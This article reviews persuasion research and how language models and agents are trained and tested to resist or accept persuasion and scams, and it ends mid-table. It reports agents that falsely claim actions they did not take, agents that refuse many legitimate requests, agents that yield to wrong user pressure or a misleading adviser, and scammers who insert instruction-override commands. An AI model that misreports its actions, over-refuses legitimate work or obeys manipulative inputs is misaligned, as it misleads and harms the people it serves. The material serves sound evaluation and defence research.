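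A persuader could use the same labels to choose its next message, for example by answering an information inquiry with facts and hesitance with a deadline. Dutt and colleagues hope to improve personalised persuasion and negotiation systems, and Valli and Nai note that understanding resistance helps persuaders neutralise it. A defender could use the labels to notice when a persuader keeps pushing after the target has refused.

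### Inoculation

Inoculation is meant to build people's resistance before they encounter an attempt to persuade them. The psychologist William McGuire developed the idea in the early 1960s, using beliefs that people rarely hear challenged, such as the value of brushing one's teeth after every meal. He reasoned that people are bad at defending such beliefs because they have never had to, much as a body that has never been exposed to a virus has no immunity to it.

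Before a strong attack on a belief, some participants received arguments for it, and others received weakened arguments against it together with rebuttals. The second approach protected the belief better, even when the later attack used different arguments. In McGuire's theory, the warning that a belief is open to attack motivates people to defend it, and they learn how from the weakened argument and its rebuttal.

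In 2010 the communication researchers John Banas and Stephen Rains pooled 54 tests of inoculation theory. Inoculated people resisted a later attack better than people who had received nothing, by 0.43 standard deviations. On a 0 to 100 scale where ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, that would be about 11 points. Inoculation also worked better than supportive arguments alone. Feeling more threatened did not clearly make people more resistant, although the theory predicts that it should. Protection weakened after about two weeks. Faunalytics' *Memory Boosters Help Misinformation Inoculation Last Longer* summarises five later experiments with 11,759 people in which reminders prolonged the effect.

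A chatbot can also give people practice in defending a belief. *Conversational Inoculation to enhance resistance to misinformation* compares talking to a GPT-4o chatbot with reading and writing exercises among 61 people. Those who talked to the chatbot resisted a later attack on their belief better than those with no preparation. They also did better than the reading and writing groups once the researchers adjusted for how easily each person was swayed. The trial was small, but the result fits the idea that people defend a belief better with arguments they have worked through.

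### Does spotting a tactic help people judge what is true?

No programme can prepare people for every false claim, so many recent ones teach people to recognise tactics instead. Each video in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* warns viewers about a tactic, explains what is wrong with it and shows a harmless example, such as an incoherent argument from the cartoon *Family Guy*.

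*Inoculation and accuracy prompting increase accuracy discernment in combination but not alone* (Pennycook, Berinsky and colleagues, 2024) tested a video about emotional manipulation in five studies with 7,286 people. The studies used headlines based on real true and false stories, and varied whether the wording was emotionally manipulative. The video helped people to spot the manipulation but not to tell true headlines from false ones. Adding a prompt to think about accuracy improved this judgement, because people believed more of the true headlines.

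Researchers disagree about whether inoculation improves judgement or only makes people more suspicious. Signal detection theory separates the two. If H is the share of true headlines that someone accepts and F is the share of false ones, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a share into a position on a bell curve. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the person tells true from false. Bias, c, rises as they become more reluctant to accept anything.

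Suppose someone accepts 80% of true headlines and 40% of false ones before playing an inoculation game, and 63% and 23% afterwards. The person now rejects 77% of the false headlines instead of 60%, but is no better at telling true from false, since d′ is still about 1.1. Only c, the general tendency to reject headlines, has changed, from −0.3 to 0.2.

*Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reanalysed five studies of the games *Bad News* and *Go Viral!* and found that inoculation made people stricter about what they accepted as true, but no better at telling true news from fake. *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* found the same when it pooled 30 experiments with 30,530 people. In that analysis, paying people did make them better at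 telling true from false, without making them stricter.

*A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) analysed 33 experiments with 37,025 people and reached the opposite conclusion. Both games and videos made people better at telling reliable news from unreliable news, without increasing bias. Stafford points out in *Helping people spot misinformation* that the experiments all came from the same research group, so a flaw in their shared materials could affect every result.

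The choice of test items could explain much of the disagreement. Suppose viewers learn to reject every emotional headline. This works well if 80% of false headlines and 20% of true ones are emotional, but if half of each are emotional, viewers reject half of both and are no better at telling true from false. Learning to spot tactics should therefore help only where the tactics are more common in false messages.

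### Rewriting a message to remove its tactics

*Proactive Defense* (Volkova, Dupree and colleagues, 2025) describes BRIES, a system designed with four parts: a Twister that writes manipulative text, a Detector that names the techniques, a Defender that rewrites the text, and an Assessor that measures the effects. In their experiments, the researchers used an existing set of synthetic texts instead of the Twister.

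The Detector is a language model with a list of 23 techniques in its prompt. GPT-4 scored an F1 above 0.90 on appeals to fear, while several models scored below 0.20 on red herrings. Small changes to the prompt had large, inconsistent effects. Adding descriptions of the techniques raised Llama 3 8B's F1 on whataboutism from 0.11 to 0.70, but lowered Gemma 2 27B's F1 on false dilemmas from 1.00 to 0.53.

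The Defender receives the text and the Detector's list of problems, with instructions to correct them, keep all the information and add no explanation. Volkova and colleagues call this inoculation, but the reader gets no warning, weakened argument or rebuttal. Rewriting the text may make it less manipulative, but it doesn't give the reader practice in resisting later messages.

The Assessor evaluated the rewriting with statistical models that estimated how the choice of language model and the technique in the text affected automated scores for features such as sentiment, sadness and moral language. One of its methods estimated the effect on sadness as 0.76 for all eight language models. Such a uniform result more likely reflects the method or the shared texts than anything specific to the models' behaviour.

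The study had no human readers, so it did not test whether the rewritten texts made anyone harder to persuade. The instruction to keep all the information is also risky when some of it is false. The Defender might rewrite the chatbot's message as "Many people your age invest, and the Summit Fund closes to new investors on Friday". This would remove the guilt but keep the false deadline, and the calmer wording might make the deadline easier to believe.

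## Training and testing language models to resist persuasion

A language model that answers questions or acts on someone's behalf can be the target of persuasion. Nobody can correct a model that never yields, so training and testing have to include challenges both when the model is right and when it is wrong.

### Persuasion-Balanced Training

In 2024, *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* introduced Persuasion-Balanced Training, which trains models both to resist persuasion and to accept it. It begins with two small language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, discussing trivia questions. They first answer separately, because otherwise the second model tends to copy the first, and then take turns replying to each other. A model acting as the persuader writes three alternative replies, one appealing to logic, one to emotion and one to its own credibility. A model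 acting as the target writes two, one after being told to be receptive and one after being told to resist. Each reply starts its own branch, which produces a tree of possible discussions. A branch ends when the models agree or after four turns.

The researchers then score every reply, y:

s(y) = correct(y) + the sum of s over the replies that directly follow y

Here correct(y) is 1 if the reply gives the right answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose the question is when Rolls-Royce bought Bentley. One model has correctly answered 1931, and the other argues for 1998. If the first model writes "I still think it was 1931" and two later replies also give 1931, its reply scores 3. If it writes "You're right, it was 1998", the models agree, the branch ends and the reply scores 0. The two replies become a training pair, with the first preferred. Other pairs come from discussions in which the model started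 out wrong and should have accepted a correction.

Pairs in which the preferred reply resisted persuasion were more common, so the researchers discarded some of them to balance the data. They fine-tuned models on the preferred replies, then used direct preference optimisation, which makes preferred replies more likely relative to rejected ones. For comparison, they trained other versions only to resist persuasion or only to accept it.

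In half of the test examples, the model's earlier answer was right and the other speaker pushed a wrong one. In the other half, the model was wrong and the speaker offered the correct answer. The table shows the percentage of each half that the model got right.

| Training | Llama 3.1 70B keeps a right answer | Llama 3.1 70B accepts a correction | Mistral 7B keeps a right answer | Mistral 7B accepts a correction |
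|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5 | 61.5 | 25.3 | 65.6 |
| Accept only | 41.7 | 66.2 | 20.9 | 62.6 |
| Resist only | 50.7 | 13.7 | 64.7 | 22.4 |
| Balanced | 80.4 | 68.7 | 53.0 | 59.2 |

Resist-only training made Mistral much better at keeping right answers, but cut its acceptance of corrections by about two-thirds. Balanced training gave both models their best overall scores, but most of the benefit was in resistance, and Mistral became slightly worse at accepting corrections. The scoring formula may partly explain this. Taken literally, it gives a model only one point for accepting a correction at once, because the branch ends there. If the model holds out, the other speaker repeats the right answer in several more replies, and each reply adds a point.

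A test that measured only resistance could have missed the damage from resist-only training. When the researchers asked Llama 3.1 70B whether it was sure of its trivia answers, the untrained model's accuracy fell from 73.1% to 40.1%. The resist-only version lost just 0.4 points, but it started at 43.9% because some training runs had produced a model that refused to answer. The balanced version's accuracy went from 73.2% to 73.4%.

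The researchers also examined what made a balanced version of Llama 3.1 8B switch answers. The probabilities it gave to its own answer and to the alternative were enough to predict about 96% of its decisions. How confident the other speaker sounded made no significant difference. The model had apparently learned to rely on its own knowledge, which is sensible for trivia, but it would still accept a false answer that it rated as plausible.

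When an untrained 70B model and an untrained 8B model debated as a team, accuracy was 8.7 points lower if the 70B model answered first than if the 8B model did, because the 70B model was then also the first to face the other's argument. Balanced training of only the 70B model removed most of that gap.

### The same pressure when the user is right and wrong

Basta and colleagues (October 2026) tested whether newer models can tell a correction from manipulation. They asked seven models questions in law, health, business, computer science, science and mathematics. Each model answered every question four times, and the researchers kept only the questions it answered the same way each time, up to 150 answered correctly and 150 answered incorrectly per model.

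A scripted user then pushed for a wrong answer if the model had been right, and for the right answer if it had been wrong. The messages were the same in both cases and gave no reasons. Some simply disagreed, some claimed expertise, some repeated the demand, and some named a textbook without reporting its contents.

The study uses sensitivity (d′) and bias (c), the same measures researchers apply to people judging headlines. Here, H is the share of conversations in which the model concedes to a user who is right, and F is the share in which it concedes to a user who is wrong. A negative c means the model concedes easily.

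Take Ministral 3B, a small model, when the user kept repeating the demand and the model's instructions warned it not to simply agree. It conceded in 84.4% of conversations when the user was right and 74.0% when the user was wrong. Since z(0.844) is 1.011 and z(0.740) is 0.643,

d′ = z(H) − z(F) = 1.011 − 0.643 = 0.37

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)] = −½ × (1.011 + 0.643) = −0.83

(The study reports 0.36 and −0.82 because it applies a small adjustment for extreme rates.) This model accepts almost anything, so its 84% acceptance rate for corrections is less impressive than it looks by itself.

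The two GPT-6 models in the study, Luna and Luna Pro, had a d′ of 1.5 to 1.8. If the assumptions behind d′ hold, then given one challenge from a user who is right and one from a user who is wrong, these models would be more inclined to concede to the right user 86% to 90% of the time, compared with about 60% for Ministral 3B.

Even so, the GPT-6 models rejected many valid corrections. When the user only disagreed, Luna conceded in 4% of conversations where the user was wrong and just 46% of those where the user was right. Llama 3.3 70B, by contrast, conceded in at least 96% of conversations whether the user was right or wrong, so its d′ and c are too unreliable to interpret.

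We can roughly rescore the 2024 training experiment with the same formula if we count every wrong final answer under false pressure as a concession. Balanced training raised Llama 3.1 70B's d′ from about 0.4 to 1.3, but its c only from −0.1 to 0.2. So training seems able to improve a model's discrimination, not just its caution, at least on trivia questions like those it trained on.

### Citations, stronger wording and a cautious instruction

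Five of the seven models were more likely to concede when the user cited a textbook than when the user expressed plain disagreement. Citing a textbook also made four of them worse at telling right users from wrong ones. In the table, "plain" includes some messages in which the user also stated an identity, such as being a student.

| Model and pressure | Concedes when user is wrong | Concedes when user is right | d′ | c |
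|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, plain | 4.0% | 46.0% | 1.64 | 0.92 |
| GPT-6 Luna, citation | 14.0% | 66.7% | 1.50 | 0.32 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, plain | 55.3% | 79.1% | 0.68 | −0.47 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, citation | 97.3% | 92.7% | −0.45 | −1.66 |
| Ministral 14B, plain | 52.7% | 83.0% | 0.89 | −0.51 |
| Ministral 14B, citation | 78.0% | 86.4% | 0.32 | −0.93 |

The drop in discrimination is surprising because the cited textbooks were real when the user was right and invented when the user was wrong. A model that recognised the real ones should have done better with citations, but DeepSeek did no better than chance when they were included.

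Stronger wording had much less effect. Four people rated how much pressure each message applied. Claims of expertise, for example, ranged from "I work in this field" to being a recognised authority on the subject. Only Ministral 14B conceded significantly more often as the wording got stronger. The GPT-6 models conceded less often, perhaps because the stronger claims sounded less believable. When the user escalated over several turns, models were nearly always most likely to give in at the first challenge.

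Basta and colleagues then gave three models an instruction, called evidence-gated revision, to re-check their answer when a user insisted or claimed expertise, but to change it only for an argument that held up, and to ask for a reason if the user gave none. This mostly made the models less willing to change their answers, rather than better at telling valid corrections from invalid ones. When users claimed expertise, GPT-6 Luna's wrongful concessions fell from 6.7% to 0.7%, but its acceptance of valid corrections also fell, from 61% to 32%. Llama's wrongful concessions fell from 97% to 11% and its valid ones from 99% to 38%. Ministral 3B hardly changed.

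Only Llama's discrimination improved significantly, partly because it stopped conceding to nearly everyone. However, the test put the instruction at a disadvantage because the scripted users never gave an argument or answered the model's questions. A model that followed the instruction properly would often have had no reason to accept a correct answer. In a real conversation, a user could explain why the model was wrong.

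### Answers and actions

A model that gives up a correct answer under pressure might also break a rule under pressure. Basta and colleagues tested this with a simulated customer-support agent that could change the email address on an account. Its policy allowed the change only if a system message showed that the user had passed verification. Users applied much the same kinds of pressure as before, but now asked the agent to change the address.

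In 960 conversations each, five of the seven models never made the change without valid verification, and they approved at least 98% of verified requests. One of the five was Llama 3.3 70B, which had given up nearly all its correct answers. Ministral 3B broke the policy in 58 of the 672 unverified conversations kept in the analysis, and 45 of those violations followed a claim of authority. Ministral 8B rarely broke the policy, but it refused half of the verified users and, for another 20%, reported a change it hadn't made.

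The most likely explanation for Llama's result is that the support agent could check the user's request against the system message, which determined whether the user was entitled to the change. On the exam questions, the model had only its own reasoning to set against the user's. The task was also simple, with 30 scenarios generated from one template, so the results don't show that these models would follow a vaguer policy equally well.

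Other evidence suggests that a model's statements are a poor guide to what it does. Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) had AI agents read an argument on a controversial topic before doing an unrelated coding or web-research task. The research tasks took 56% longer after a persuasive argument than after a neutral conversation. But agents that changed their stated opinion more easily did not reliably show larger changes in how they worked, and research activity rose whether or not the argument had persuaded the agent.

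### Good and bad advisers

Agents increasingly take advice from other agents, which may be trying to help or mislead them. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026), first posted in February and updated in October with newer models, tested how agents handle such advice. Six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, had to find a safe download among websites that included malicious ones, choose the best of several online listings while avoiding a scam, or pick the code change that fixed a security flaw. GPT-5 acted as an adviser with access to the correct answer and secret instructions either to help the agent or to mislead it.

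Without advice, the agents solved about 71% of the tasks. Good advice raised this to 91%, and bad advice cut it to about 31%. Being good at a task gave little protection, since success without advice had no significant correlation with success under bad advice.

The agents followed bad advice even though, on average, they rated it poorly when the researchers asked them to assess it. On a scale from −1 (harmful to the goal) to +1 (ideal), their ratings of the recommended action averaged −0.47 for bad advice and +0.54 for good advice. Robinson and colleagues conclude that the agents trusted the adviser without using the judgement they had. This is plausible, although averages can hide many individual mistakes. The agents also rated only the action, and would still have to infer the adviser's intentions from it.

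The researchers tried two remedies. In an awareness prompt, they warned the agent that the advice might be manipulative and told it to follow the advice only if it believed the advice was correct. The other remedy, a "vigilance harness", keeps the adviser's wording out of the agent's decision. One query extracts the action the adviser recommends. A second query, which does not include the advice, rates that action with a value v between −1 and 1. A third chooses an action independently.

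The harness also tracks how useful the adviser seems, as a number λ between 0 and 1. It updates λ in three steps:

ℓ = (1 + v) / 2

p = ℓ × λ / [ℓ × λ + (1 − ℓ) × (1 − λ)]

new λ = λ + 0.5 × |v| × (p − λ)

Here ℓ is the likelihood that the advice is well meant, and p is the estimate Bayes' rule gives after taking ℓ into account. The last step moves λ only part of the way towards p, and less far when v is close to zero. If the adviser and the agent recommend different actions, the harness follows the adviser only if λ is higher than τ, an estimate of how well the agent does alone.

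Suppose λ starts at 0.5 and τ is 0.7. If the recommended action is rated −0.6, ℓ and p are both 0.2 and λ falls to 0.41, so the agent makes its own choice. If the rating is +0.6, λ rises only to 0.59, and the agent still makes its own choice. On a first decision, the agent would follow the advice only if its rating were above about 0.89, but good advice received an average rating of 0.54.

This helps explain the results. The percentages in the next table come from the study's averages.

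| Method | Tasks solved with bad advice | Tasks solved with good advice |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 31% | 91% |
| Awareness prompt | 49% | 76% |
| Vigilance harness | 67% | 74% |
| Ignoring all advice | 71% | 71% |

The harness protects against bad advice much better than the prompt does, especially in the coding tasks, where the prompt made almost no difference. But it also loses most of the benefit of good advice. With these settings, an agent using the harness does about as well as one that ignores all advice. A developer who expected mostly honest advisers could lower τ, but dishonest advisers would then do more harm. The agent would need more accurate ratings of the recommended actions to do better with both kinds of adviser.

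### Stated beliefs and confidence

Much of the research on resistance tests only whether models hold on to correct answers. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (Huang, Kwak and An, January 2026) tested six older models this way, using 1,236 yes-or-no questions about general facts, medical research and whether a social media post was hateful. GPT-4o wrote up to four messages arguing for the wrong answer. After each message, the researchers asked the question again outside the conversation, so that a polite reply to the persuader wouldn't count as a change of mind. A model's robustness score is 100 minus the percentage of questions on which it went from right to wrong.

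Average robustness ranged from 3.5 for Llama 3.2 3B to 71.7 for GPT-4o mini. Larger models weren't always more robust. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 scored 49.3, while the 72-billion-parameter version scored 32.5. Models were least robust on medical questions, with an average score of 18.0, compared with 43.5 on general facts.

The same tactic could also have opposite effects on different models. When the persuader claimed a supervisory role, GPT-4o mini became slightly less robust on general facts, while Mistral 7B's score rose from 8.9 to 27.4. A defence designed around one model's weaknesses may therefore give another model little protection.

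When Huang and colleagues asked models how confident they were, robustness fell in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and question set. They had expected that asking this might steady the models, because people who express an attitude repeatedly tend to hold it more firmly. GPT-4o mini lost about 19 points on average, but Mistral 7B gained 36 points on general facts in the simplest condition. The study doesn't establish why robustness fell, but asking about confidence may bring out doubts that would otherwise not have affected the answer.

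A model's stated confidence could still be useful as a warning, because it tended to decline before the model changed its answer. But prompting a model for its confidence after every message might make the model easier to persuade.

The researchers then tried to make the models more robust. They instructed the models to keep correct answers despite persuasive arguments. Separately, they fine-tuned each model on 400 examples of questions where a model had given in. The table shows robustness on held-out examples of the same kind, when the models were not asked for their confidence.

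| Model | No defence | Instruction | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 60.1 | 95.0 | 98.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 35.7 | 72.1 | 79.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 33.1 | 59.5 | 63.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 39.2 | 41.8 | 41.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.1 | 39.2 | 13.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.1 | 24.5 | 11.5 |

The instruction alone produced most of the improvement in the three models that fine-tuning helped most, and it worked considerably better than fine-tuning for both Llama models. Part of the difference may come from the training method, since the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's service and the others with a technique that trains only a small set of added parameters.

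The score of 98.6 also doesn't show whether the model would accept a good argument. The persuader was always wrong, so a model that had learned to reject every argument would score equally well. The resist-only models of 2024 and the evidence-gated instruction both show that this can happen.

### Agents with money to lose

An agent that can make payments may cause far more harm by giving in than one that only answers questions. *SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, November 2026) measured this in simulated apps for payments, shopping, travel, work and other everyday activities. In each of 320 tasks, half in Chinese and half in English, GPT-5.4 played a scammer who posed as someone the agent's owner knew or trusted. The scammer could only send messages. The agent could check the scammer's story by searching for information or contacting people, at least in the easier tasks.

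The benchmark records whether an attack succeeds and how much money the agent loses. An attack succeeds if the agent makes an unauthorised payment or gives away login details, so the success rate alone doesn't distinguish a trivial loss from a ruinous one. He and colleagues also count how many suspicious claims the agent checked and how often it falsely said it had done something, such as calling the police.

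In a separate set of tasks, genuine contacts made legitimate requests. The next table shows results for the Chinese tasks, with losses as averages per task and false reports of action as totals.

| Agent | Loss (yuan) | Attacks that succeeded | Claims checked | False reports of action | Legitimate requests completed | Legitimate requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 67 | 16.9% | 13.8% | 54 | – | – |
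| GPT-5.4 | 53 | 18.1% | 9.5% | 64 | 27.5% | 45.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 142 | 35.0% | 17.9% | 195 | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| GLM-5 | 1,932 | 61.8% | 15.3% | 187 | 100% | 0% |
| GLM-5 with safety prompt | 722 | 36.9% | 31.8% | 221 | 90.0% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3,536 | 84.3% | 9.9% | 120 | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 562 | 38.8% | 24.7% | 37 | 87.5% | 5.0% |

GPT-5.4 lost the least money among the agents without extra instructions or training, but it completed barely a quarter of the legitimate requests. Its low losses are therefore due more to a general reluctance to pay than to an ability to recognise scams. Slightly fewer attacks succeeded against GPT-6 than against GPT-5.4, but GPT-6 lost slightly more money. The researchers tested GPT-6 only in Chinese and not on legitimate requests, so its results could also be due to general caution.

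A safety prompt that told agents to verify identities before paying reduced the number of successful attacks on GLM-5 and cut its losses per successful attack by about 37%. The prompt also made GLM-5 check more claims, but GLM-5 gave more false reports of what it had done. With the same prompt, GPT-5.4 lost nothing and 0.6% of attacks succeeded, but it refused 55% of legitimate requests.

The last row of the table shows a small model that the researchers trained in the same simulated environment. An attacker model wrote scam scenarios and revised them based on the defender's responses. The defender earned rewards for checking claims and resisting pressure, and penalties for risky actions such as transferring money. The training also included two legitimate requests for every three attacks, and the defender earned rewards for carrying out those requests correctly. Like Persuasion-Balanced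 Training, this discourages the defender from refusing everything.

Training cut the model's average loss by 84%. The trained model completed 77.5% of the legitimate requests after checking them, compared with 12.5% before training. But GPT-5.4 played the attacker in both training and testing, so the model may have learned to handle GPT-5.4's attacks in particular. The legitimate requests also lacked the scams' urgency, so their tone may have made them easy to recognise.

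Results varied with the language and the kind of attack. Attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 18.1% of the time in Chinese and 43.1% in English. The Chinese rate rose to 68.8% when the scammer also inserted commands aimed at overriding the agent's instructions. Adding such commands lowered the success rate against Claude Opus 4.6 from 35.0% to 15.6%, apparently because they alerted it to the attack.

Checking a story also works only if the agent can reach someone honest. Attacks succeeded much more often once the agent could no longer reach anyone, and in the hardest tasks the scammer's accomplices answered the agent's calls and messages. In one of those conversations, a DeepSeek agent used all five available ways to check the story, received confirmation each time, and made six payments totalling $6,550.

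## Protecting a person during a live conversation

A defender that protects a person can usually only warn them, and the person still makes the decision, whereas an AI agent that suspects a scam can refuse to pay. Scams are the easiest case to start with because people rarely dispute that a scammer's influence is unjustified.

### Two systems for detecting scams in chat

*Defending Against Social Engineering Attacks in the Age of LLMs* (Ai, Kumarage and colleagues, 2024) introduces ConvoSentinel, an early scam detector built on language models. It is designed to detect social engineering, in which an attacker talks someone into giving away information or access. The paper's 1,400 conversations, all written by GPT-4 Turbo, imitate LinkedIn messages from strangers who say they are recruiters, journalists, research funders or academic collaborators. In about half, the stranger has a malicious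 purpose.

The system works in three stages:

1. A small trained language model reads each of the stranger's messages and flags requests for sensitive information, such as a date of birth.
2. For each flagged message, the system takes the message and the few before it, then finds the three most similar excerpts in a database of labelled conversations. Llama 2 uses these as examples to decide whether the request looks malicious.
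3. GPT-4 Turbo reads the whole conversation together with the results of the first two stages and decides whether it is an attack.

The second stage can also produce a verdict by itself, using the score

r = flagged messages judged malicious / all flagged messages

and calling the conversation an attack if r is above 0.2. If a recruiter asks for sensitive information five times and Llama 2 judges two of the requests malicious, r is 0.4.

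This rule scored a macro F1 of 0.75 on 360 test conversations, and the full ConvoSentinel system scored 0.80. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.78 with only two labelled examples, so the extra stages added about 0.02, which could be due to chance. The stages made more difference to cost, because they shortened the prompts by 61.5%. They also helped early in a conversation. After five messages, ConvoSentinel scored 0.74 and GPT-4 Turbo about 0.69.

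ConvoSentinel's first two stages do nothing until the stranger asks for sensitive information. In *Personalized Attacks of Social Engineering in Multi-turn Conversations*, Kumarage, Johnson and colleagues (2025) point out that attackers often build trust before they ask. They simulated 1,350 conversations and found that detectors performed worst on attacks where the attacker had won the victim's trust but had not yet got what they wanted.

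The SE-OmniGuard system divides the work among several small models. One checks for signs that the stranger is exploiting the victim's personality, another identifies the stranger's strategy from a fixed list, and another tracks the sensitive information exchanged. A larger model, GPT-4o mini, uses their outputs to classify the conversation as an attack or not. No formula combines the outputs, so there is no threshold like ConvoSentinel's 0.2 to adjust.

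| System | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with examples | 0.668 | 0.517 |
| ConvoSentinel, with newer models | 0.680 | 0.640 |
| SE-OmniGuard | 0.813 | 0.815 |

The published scores imply that half of the test conversations were attacks. If so, SE-OmniGuard caught about 82% of the attacks but flagged about 19% of the harmless conversations, while GPT-4o caught 38% of the attacks and flagged 4% of the harmless conversations. At those rates, if one conversation in 50 were an attack, about 8% of SE-OmniGuard's flags would be correct. For messages from funding agencies, SE-OmniGuard flagged roughly 40% of the harmless conversations.

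SE-OmniGuard also received a description of the victim's personality. A real defender would have to infer this from the person's messages, and the resulting profile would help an attacker who got hold of it.

Both studies used language models for both the victims and the attackers, which limits what we can learn from them about people. Ai and colleagues found that over 90% of simulated targets gave away at least some information in the clearest attacks. But they had instructed the targets to be "too gullible and trusting of strangers", so the result is a poor guide to how people, or models without that instruction, would respond.

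### Warning a renter in time

A detector's score on finished conversations doesn't show whether it would have warned anyone in time. *Beyond Detection* (Xu, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 300 conversations about renting a home. Five language models read each conversation in up to five steps. After every message from the person offering the home, the model chose whether the renter should continue, verify something, heed a warning or stop, and identified what was wrong, if anything.

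Sixty of the conversations were legitimate. The other 240 were scams, divided equally among four faults:

- The contact is not who they claim to be, or has no authority to act for the landlord.
- The contact may be genuine but has no control over this particular home.
- The renter doesn't have enough independent evidence to tell whether the offer is real.
- The contact and the home check out, but the payment or application goes through an unauthorised channel.

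In the table, an intervention is any advice other than to continue. The last column, calculated from the published rates, gives d′, a measure of how well each model separated scams from legitimate offers.

| Model | Intervened in scams | Intervened before the risky request | Named the right fault when first intervening | Intervened in legitimate cases | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0% | 0% | – | 0% | – |
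| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.2% | 20.8% | 48.3% | 31.7% | −0.2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 50.0% | 50.0% | 89.2% | 1.7% | 2.1 |
| GPT-4o | 55.4% | 55.4% | 61.7% | 20.0% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.3% | 96.3% | 84.4% | 1.7% | 3.9 |

None of the five models ever endorsed the scammer's request, so a test of unsafe compliance alone would have given them all a perfect score, including Qwen, which never warned anyone.

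Failing to intervene was a bigger problem than intervening late. Three of the four models that intervened always did so before the contact asked for documents and a fee, and Llama did so in 50 of 58 cases. Llama's main weakness was that it interrupted legitimate landlords slightly more often than scammers. GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o protected similar shares of renters, but GPT-4o raised 12 false alarms in 60 legitimate cases and GPT-4.1 mini raised one. Some of these alarms may have done little harm, because advice to verify something counts as a false alarm even if the renter only has to make a phone call.

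A warning can also identify the wrong problem. When the contact had no control over the home, Claude intervened in most of the 60 cases but correctly identified the problem in only 16. A renter who is warned to check that the agent works for the letting company may find that the agent does, and then pay for a flat that the agent has no right to let.

Xu and colleagues also wrote each scam in three styles, without changing the facts. Llama intervened in 32.5% of scams with obvious signs such as urgency, but in only 17.5% of those in neutral language. Claude's diagnoses were equally accurate in all three styles. A polite scammer could easily evade a defender that reacts mainly to tone.

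The conversations came from 20 fictional rental scenarios, and the scammer's lines were fixed in advance. A real scammer could respond to a renter's doubts with forged documents or an accomplice posing as a helpful colleague. No renters took part in the study, so it measured whether the models would give a warning, but not whether anyone would heed it.

### Scam alerts on phones

Phone calls leave less time for a warning. *It Warned Me Just at the Right Moment* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a trade-off between recall and timeliness. A detector that waits has more evidence and catches more scams, but by then the caller may already have the victim's bank details.

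Labels for whole calls don't teach a detector when to give a warning. *Before the Warning Comes Too Late* (2026) trained a detector called StreamFraudNet on such labels, using scripted dialogues and synthetic speech. The system processed speech faster than real time on a server, but a simpler network scored higher at every tested point in the call. The researchers conclude that the field needs recordings with the start of the fraud marked, so that training can reward an early warning.

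Phone companies have nevertheless introduced call detectors. In February 2026, South Korea's science ministry urged people to turn on the alerts offered by Samsung and the country's three mobile carriers, Asia Business Daily reports. Google has a similar feature, Scam Detection. Google's *Staying One Step Ahead* lists it as available on Pixel phones in 12 countries and on Samsung's Galaxy S26 in the United States. According to Google's *Use Scam Detection*, the feature is off by default, and the phone processes the audio without storing it or sending it anywhere.

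The published results of these systems are hard to interpret. One of the carriers, KT, launched its alerts in January 2025 and soon reported an accuracy of 90.3%. But as the telecoms news site Commsrisk explains, this figure covers only the 1,528 calls that the system flagged and KT could verify. It is therefore closer to precision than to accuracy, and it leaves out the scams that the system missed and the flagged calls that nobody could check.

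KT also estimated that the alerts had prevented losses of about 16 billion won. Asia Business Daily reports that the estimate uses the average loss in a phone scam, 41 million won. Of the flagged calls, 392 were confirmed as scams, either through the police blacklist or because the caller had impersonated an official, and 392 times 41 million is almost exactly 16 billion. KT seems to have assumed that each of those calls would otherwise have caused an average loss. Many scam calls fail without any alert, so the real saving was probably much smaller.

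The same report mentions false alarms during ordinary calls about bills and overdue payments. Financial News reports that KT's system analysed 14.6 million calls in the first half of 2025 and prevented an estimated 71 billion won in losses. If KT calculated the losses the same way, they correspond to about 1,700 scams, or one in every 8,400 calls. Wrongly flagging even 1% of calls would produce about 146,000 false alarms.

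Another carrier, LG Uplus, reported 95% accuracy and about 5,500 detections a month, according to GSMA's *Real time On device Vishing Detection and Anti DeepVoice Protection* (2025). These figures show that phones can run live detectors at scale. But to judge how well the detectors protect people, we also need to know how many scams they miss and how often people hang up after an alert.

### AI Watchdog

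The right response to a scam call is to hang up. A manipulative chatbot is harder to deal with because many of its replies may be useful and the person may want to keep talking.

Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, studied this situation with 150 people in the United States. Each participant used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and to research a presentation about social media. In 10 of its 28 replies, the chatbot had instructions to use a "dark pattern":

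- flattering the user
- favouring a brand
- claiming human memories or feelings
- slipping in a topic that the user hadn't raised
- encouraging something harmful

After each of these replies, the participant made a choice. In one case, the chatbot praised one hotel at length and described the alternative in one plain sentence. The hotel it favoured had lower ratings and cost more, and participants could check both facts through a link.

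The defender is an animated dog that sits beside the chat. A separate language model, Llama 3.3 70B, checks every reply. When the model detects a dark pattern, the dog barks, names the suspected pattern and asks the user a question about the exchange. It doesn't recommend a choice.

The researchers randomly assigned 30 people to each of five groups. Two groups saw the warnings during the conversation, and one of these had to type a response to each warning before continuing. Two others saw no warnings but received a briefing beforehand, a form of inoculation, and one of these also had to write an example of a dark pattern. The fifth group had no help. Compliance is the share of the 10 choices in which a participant did what the chatbot was steering them to do.

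| Group | Compliance | Dark patterns that participants flagged |
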